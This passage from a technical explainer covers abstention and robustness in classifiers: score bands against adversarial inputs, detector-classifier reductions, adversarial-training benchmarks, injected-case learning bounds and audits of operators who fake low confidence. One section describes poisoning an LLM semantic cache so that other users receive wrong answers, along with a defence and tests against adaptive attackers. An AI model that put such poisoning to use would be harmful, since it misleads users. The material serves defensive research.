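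The number of validators does not depend on the length of the journey. If Rejectron ran separately at every step, the number of recorded journeys needed would grow with the square of the number of steps, so a 100-step journey would need 10,000 times as many as a single step. SeqRejectron avoids this factor when the total penalty for a journey's mistakes has a fixed limit. If the expert chooses at random between actions, halving the permitted error takes at least eight times as many recorded journeys, instead of about four.

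The basic guarantee assumes that the same expert acts in both environments and that the expert's policy belongs to the class the owner specified. The guarantee weakens gradually if these assumptions are slightly wrong. If the new environment contains only situations that never occur in the training records, the program may have to stop at once, because even unlimited records would not show what the expert would do there.

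The guarantee counts only the losses before the program stops. Goel and colleagues give the example of a car trained on dry roads that meets a blizzard and pulls over. If it stopped in the middle of a motorway, the formula would include no further losses. The owner therefore has to provide a safe way to stop, and the car may have to use it on the icy road that its training did not cover.

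## What happens when someone manipulates the input?

A change in the data can also be deliberate. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a system answer wrongly or abstain. A stranger at a security gate wants the wrong answer, "like", while a saboteur may only want the gate to leave so many visitors undecided that its guards cannot keep up. If the guards can check 100 visitors an hour and the gate normally sends them 60, another 140 undecided visitors an hour would make the queue grow by 100 an hour.

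A wrong "like" raises selective risk, while a needless abstention lowers coverage, so a test that reports only errors would miss an attacker who causes needless abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 research by Lorenz and colleagues in which attackers could make a classifier abstain on many inputs. These abstentions make the service less available or more dependent on expensive human work.

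### How much protection does a band give?

Suppose that altering an input by a given distance changes its similarity score by at most L times that distance. If L is 2 and the attacker can alter the input by 0.05, the score changes by at most 0.1. With cut-offs of 0.40 and 0.65, the undecided band is 0.25 wide. To turn "unlike" into "like", the attacker would have to raise the score by at least 0.25, which is impossible here. In general, a definite answer cannot flip to the opposite one if

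L × size of the alteration < width of the band

With these numbers, an alteration must be at least 0.125 to flip a pair. With a single cut-off, the width is zero, so even a tiny alteration can flip a pair that scores just below it.

The band does not protect every pair, however:

| Original score | Original answer | Other answer the attacker can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 or less | unlike | none |
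| above 0.30, up to 0.40 | unlike | undecided |
| above 0.40, up to 0.50 | undecided | unlike |
| between 0.50 and 0.55 | undecided | none |
| 0.55 to just below 0.65 | undecided | like |
| 0.65 to just below 0.75 | like | undecided |
| 0.75 or more | like | none |

Two strangers whose photographs score 0.60 are already in the undecided band, and an alteration of 0.025 is enough to change the judgement to "like". The saboteur wants an employee to be judged undecided, and an alteration only slightly larger than 0.025 can do this to an employee who scores 0.70.

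The table follows from a rule that *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) proves for classifiers that abstain when their uncertainty score is above a threshold. The decision to answer or abstain stays the same if the score is further from the threshold than the alteration can move it.

The gate's owner can use the same rule to protect the undecided pairs. If the owner trusts "like" only for original scores of 0.65 or more, an upper cut-off of 0.75 ensures that every accepted pair had such a score before any alteration. But employees' pairs that score between 0.65 and 0.75 are then undecided even when nobody is attacking the gate.

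All of this depends on L. If L were 100, an alteration of 0.05 could change the score by up to 5, and no band on a scale from 0 to 1 would be wide enough. The owner cannot establish L by trying many alterations, because an attacker might find one that changes the score more than any the owner tried.

### From detecting an alteration to resisting it

Much of the research on adversarial inputs concerns photographs with changes that people can barely see. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that abstaining on an altered photograph and classifying it correctly are closely related tasks, although abstaining sounds easier.

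In this proof, a detector is a classifier that can abstain. It is robust at distance ε for a photograph if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either abstains or gives the right answer. The condition on the original excludes a detector that abstains on everything. Because abstaining on an altered version counts as a success, the definition covers attacks meant to cause a wrong answer but not those meant to cause an abstention.

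Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the photograph. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it abstains, search all the images within ε/2 of the photograph for one on which it does not abstain, and use the answer for that image.

Suppose that ε is 8 and an attacker has altered a photograph by 4. The original is within 4 of the altered version, and the detector answers on the original, so the search always finds an image. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. Within that distance, a robust detector is right whenever it answers, so the classifier's answer is right.

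Error-correcting codes have the same property. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by having it abstain whenever some image within ε/2 would get a different answer. This detector also abstains on unaltered photographs near the boundary between two classes, so its accuracy on ordinary photographs may be no higher than the classifier's accuracy under attack. If computing time is no obstacle, the option to abstain therefore about doubles the distance at which a model can be robust.

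Tramèr used the result to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. One detector from 2019 was claimed to handle 75% of photographs correctly at a distance of 2.9, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier known reached 30% at that distance. Most of the developers had tested their detector only against a fixed set of attacks, none designed to defeat it. Other researchers later broke many of these systems.

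The reduction does not prove such claims false, because a very slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely, since a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power does. Results for systems with proven robustness also fit the factor of two. One classifier was provably right on 39% of photographs when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255 of its range, and a detector achieved 37% when the limit was 8/255.

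### Ordinary accuracy against robustness

The reduction also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain tasks, any classifier with a low enough error rate on ordinary inputs must have a high error rate under alterations of some size ε. By Tramèr's theorem, the same trade-off holds for detectors at 2ε, although Tramèr's paper prints ε/2.

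An invented example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose photographs have one bold feature that indicates the right class 90% of the time, and many faint features that together indicate it 99% of the time. A classifier has to rely on the faint features to reach 99% accuracy. If someone alters a photograph to cancel the faint features, the classifier can only guess, but a detector can check whether they are missing and abstain.

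An alteration twice as large reverses the faint features, which then point to the wrong class as strongly as they did to the right one. The detector could still abstain whenever the faint features disagree with the bold one. But if the two kinds of feature err independently, they also disagree on about 11% of ordinary photographs, so the detector would abstain on far more photographs than the 1% it originally got wrong.

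### Training a network on evidence

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on altered images. In July 2026, Sournac and colleagues tested whether classifiers trained this way also abstain on the right cases. They compared six existing training methods with a new one, EV-AT, using the same network and training budget for each.

An EV-AT network computes an amount of evidence for each class. It adds 1 to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities. Evidence of 8, 0 and 1 for three classes becomes 9, 1 and 2, which gives probabilities of 75%, 8% and 17%. With no evidence, each class gets a third. The classifier abstains if the entropy of these probabilities is too high.

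The training rewards right answers on the original images and penalises the network when its evidence for an image differs from its evidence for an altered version. It adds 1 to each amount of evidence and compares the logarithms of the totals, so a rise in the total from 2 to 4 counts the same as a rise from 20 to 40.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with basic variation of the training images. The corrupted images have distortions such as noise and blur. In the attacked images, each colour value could be changed by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The last three columns show the AUGRC multiplied by 100. The AUGRC averages the share of accepted errors over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

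| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, attacked | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, corrupted | AUGRC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT (plain adversarial training) | 85.1% | 76.1% | 51.6% | 2.79 | 5.58 | 12.32 |
| AT-AWP | 85.3% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 2.96 | 6.00 | 11.64 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 75.9% | 52.9% | 3.83 | 6.90 | 12.82 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 76.6% | 55.9% | 3.58 | 6.49 | 11.26 |
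| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 76.7% | 56.2% | 3.48 | 6.40 | 11.27 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 76.0% | 50.4% | 3.67 | 6.82 | 14.03 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 79.9% | 55.4% | 2.20 | 4.58 | 10.70 |

EV-AT had the lowest (best) AUGRC in all three conditions, although TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT were slightly more accurate on attacked images. Among the older methods, higher accuracy did not always come with better abstention. IKL-AT was more accurate than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%) but had a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85), averaged over clean and attacked images and four ways of varying the training images.

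Solving the AUGRC formula for r separates ranking from accuracy. On attacked images, a right answer outranked a wrong one about 97.5% of the time with plain adversarial training, 97.0% with EV-AT and 93.2% with IKL-AT. EV-AT therefore beat plain adversarial training by making fewer errors, and beat IKL-AT by ranking its answers better.

Part of EV-AT's performance also comes from an older technique, AWP, which alters the network's weights as well as the images during training. In a test that varied the training images in a different way, removing AWP lowered EV-AT's average accuracy on clean and attacked images from 71.5% to 68.5%, the same as TRADES-AWP. EV-AT's AUGRC, where lower is better, rose from 6.67 to 8.21, still slightly better than TRADES-AWP's 8.45.

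These classifiers remain vulnerable. In the same setting, three of the older methods could answer only 18% to 26% of attacked images while keeping their error rate at 5%. The tests used attacks designed to cause wrong answers, so they do not measure how many right answers an attacker could push into the undecided band. The AUGRC would not show this either, because it averages over all cut-offs instead of fixing one.

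### Poisoned answers in a semantic cache

An attacker can also try to make a semantic cache store a wrong answer that other users later receive. The attack works if the stored question is similar enough to one that people commonly ask. A similarity cut-off strict enough to stop poisoned entries also rejects many valid matches, because the similarity scores of valid and invalid matches overlap.

The defence that Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026 uses the text itself, comparing shortened versions of the stored question with the user's question. Removing words from a genuine paraphrase usually lowers the similarity. If the similarity rises instead, the stored question probably contains something that the user did not ask for.

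The extra words may be harmless. For example, removing the first sentence from "Please tell me. What is the longest English word in the dictionary?" makes it more similar to a plain version of the question. A second check therefore looks for signs that the extra words influenced the stored answer, such as words that appear in both the extra text and the answer but not in the user's question. The cache rejects a match, and runs the language model instead, only if the match fails both checks. Among stored questions with harmless instructions, the second check reduced wrongful rejections from 48–94% to 6–13%.

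Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on three groups of about 800 poisoned entries. They set every method to reject about 5% of valid matches. These are the shares of poisoned entries that each method blocked:

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Added time per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity cut-off | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 milliseconds |
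| New defence | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.02 milliseconds |

An attack counts as successful only if the stored answer is also wrong. The success rate fell from 30.0% to 0.6% in the first group, from 80.2% to 2.6% in the second and from 91.6% to 1.4% in the third. A false-positive rate of 5% is tolerable here because a wrongly rejected match only leads to another call to the language model. It would be much harder to accept if a person had to review every rejection.

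The researchers also tested five kinds of attacker who adapted to the defence. The attackers' success rates ranged from 0% to 58.7% without the defence and from 0% to 8.7% with it. The attacker with the highest rates knew the exact wording of the user's future question, and was tested on only 48 targets.

Another attacker knew the detection rule and its cut-offs. The defence stopped every attempt on only 33% of that attacker's targets, but the attack's success rate fell from 26.2% to 2.5%. Reducing the signs of poisoning tends to make the attack less effective, and most of the entries that passed the checks did not contain the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

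The defence is much less useful against accidental mismatches. On a stream of web searches, about 86% of the matches at a cut-off of 0.90 were wrong according to the benchmark's labels. The defence rejected 5.0% of the valid matches and 3.5% of all matches, which implies that it caught only about 3% of the wrong ones. On chat prompts, the same calculation gives about 35%. A cache's owner therefore still needs another way to control accidental mismatches. The owner should also store the whole request with each answer, because the defence cannot check text that the cache leaves out.

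### When abstaining on injected cases is free

The cache receives genuine and poisoned questions in a single stream. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced a mathematical model of such streams in 2023. A program receives T cases one at a time and must answer or abstain on each. Some are ordinary cases from a fixed source and an attacker injects the rest, but the program isn't told which are which. After each case it receives the right answer, which always follows a single fixed rule. The model resembles PQ learning, except that the program has no clean training data and cannot wait for a whole batch.

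The total error is

wrong answers on all cases + abstentions on ordinary cases

Suppose a program gives 40 wrong answers and abstains on 60 ordinary cases and 3,000 injected ones. Its total error is 100, because abstentions on injected cases don't count. If they did, an attacker could raise the total without limit by injecting more confusing cases.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. When it abstains, it waits, so on injected cases it is no slower than a processor that never guesses. The measure suits a staffed security gate less well, because the guards would have to check all 3,000 injected cases.

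The achievable error depends on whether the program can use the distribution of the ordinary cases. If it can, Blanchard and colleagues guarantee, for any positive number β that the owner chooses,

wrong answers ≤ d × ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

expected abstentions on ordinary cases ≤ 2T / β

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how complex the possible rules are. It is 1 for rules with a single threshold, such as a width above which every lump is malignant. With a million cases and β equal to a million, such a program gives at most 48 wrong answers and abstains on at most two ordinary cases on average, however many of the million the attacker injects. The 2023 paper's limit on wrong answers grew with d² instead of d.

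The method answers when a mistake would be informative. Suppose the threshold for lumps could be anywhere from 11 to 13 millimetres, and 20% of ordinary lumps fall in that gap. The program gives an answer for a lump of 12 millimetres because a mistake would narrow the gap considerably. Once the gap contains hardly any ordinary lumps, the program can abstain inside it and still rarely abstain on an ordinary case.

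For more complex rules, the program replaces the gap with a general measure of the remaining uncertainty. Every mistake reduces this measure by at least a quarter. The measure starts below (1 + β)ᵈ and cannot fall below 1, which limits the number of wrong answers.

### The price of an unknown distribution

Without knowing the distribution, the program cannot tell whether a gap contains few ordinary cases. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the expected total error can then grow at least in proportion to √T, even when d is 1.

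In a simplified version of the argument, the attacker divides a million cases into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. One randomly chosen block contains the ordinary cases, and the injected cases in the others look just as ordinary. Each case therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ordinary, so abstaining adds 0.001 to the expected error. The attacker chooses the cases so that answering adds at least about 0.00037 on average. Whatever the program does, its expected total error is at least about 370, compared with at most 50 when it can use the distribution.

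Blanchard and colleagues work out how a program can trade wrong answers for abstentions if the attacker fixes all the injections in advance. For any α from 0 up to but not including 1, the program can limit wrong answers to the order of Tᵅ and abstentions on ordinary cases to the order of d × T¹⁻ᵅ. The product of these two limits is d × T for every α, so reducing the limit on wrong answers to a tenth makes the limit on abstentions ten times larger.

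With a million cases and d = 1, this could mean about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 abstentions, or 100 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions, ignoring constant factors. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general. Essentially the same trade-off is possible when the program is given the right answer only for cases it has answered, as happens when users rate its answers.

The known limits are weaker if the attacker can react to the program's behaviour. For rules that divide a plane with a straight line, Edelman and Goel limit the total error over T cases to roughly T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million cases, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Blanchard and colleagues have a better bound for very long streams, but it includes a term of order p⁵(ln T)⁵, where p is the number of measurements. For two measurements and a million cases, this term is about 16 million, which is more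 than the number of cases, so the bound is useless at that length.

All these results assume that every label is right. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some of the arguments in the 2023 paper and, for rules with a single threshold, extends the model to labels with random errors. A single label can't then rule out part of the gap with certainty, so the program has to decide how much evidence it needs before narrowing the gap.

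### Operators who manufacture uncertainty

A system's operator may also manipulate it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender changes its model so that it has low confidence in its predictions about them, then puts them through a long review or makes extra demands until they give up. Regulators see few outright refusals, and auditors who check accuracy find nothing wrong because the model still predicts correctly who will repay.

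The researchers showed that such a change is possible on several datasets. In the credit data, for instance, they targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The table gives the calibration error averaged over all cases and in the range of confidence where the manipulation placed the targeted group:

| Data | Share of cases targeted | Accuracy before and after | Average calibration error before and after | Calibration error in the affected range |
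|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| Income | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from photographs | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |
| Objects in photographs | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.585 |

Accuracy barely changed, but calibration did. If a model has 60% confidence in its predictions for 100 applicants and 94 of those predictions are right, it is much less confident than it should be. An auditor can find this by comparing confidence with accuracy within each confidence range. Checking only the average could miss a large error that affects few people.

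The auditor must also check that the reported confidence comes from the lender's real model, which the lender may want to keep secret. Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a model so it cannot switch models during the audit. The auditor then supplies labelled cases, and the lender proves that the committed model produced the confidence values and that the calibration error in every range is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

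The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, so an audit of 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. It took 333 seconds per case for the model that estimated age from photographs, so an audit of the same size would take almost four days. An auditor of a large model may have to use fewer cases or spread the work over several computers.

A failed audit gives the auditor a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the operator acted dishonestly, because models can be badly calibrated by accident. The operator can make the manipulation harder to detect by lowering confidence less, but then fewer of the targeted people fall into the undecided band.

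A pass is informative only if the auditor's cases include enough people from the affected group. A random sample of 1,000 cases from the credit data would contain only about 22 of the targeted applicants. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the targeted cases from the test data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. The auditor should therefore add cases from groups that the operator might have a motive to exclude. The auditor should also compare coverage between groups, since even a well-calibrated model may abstain more often for some people than for others.
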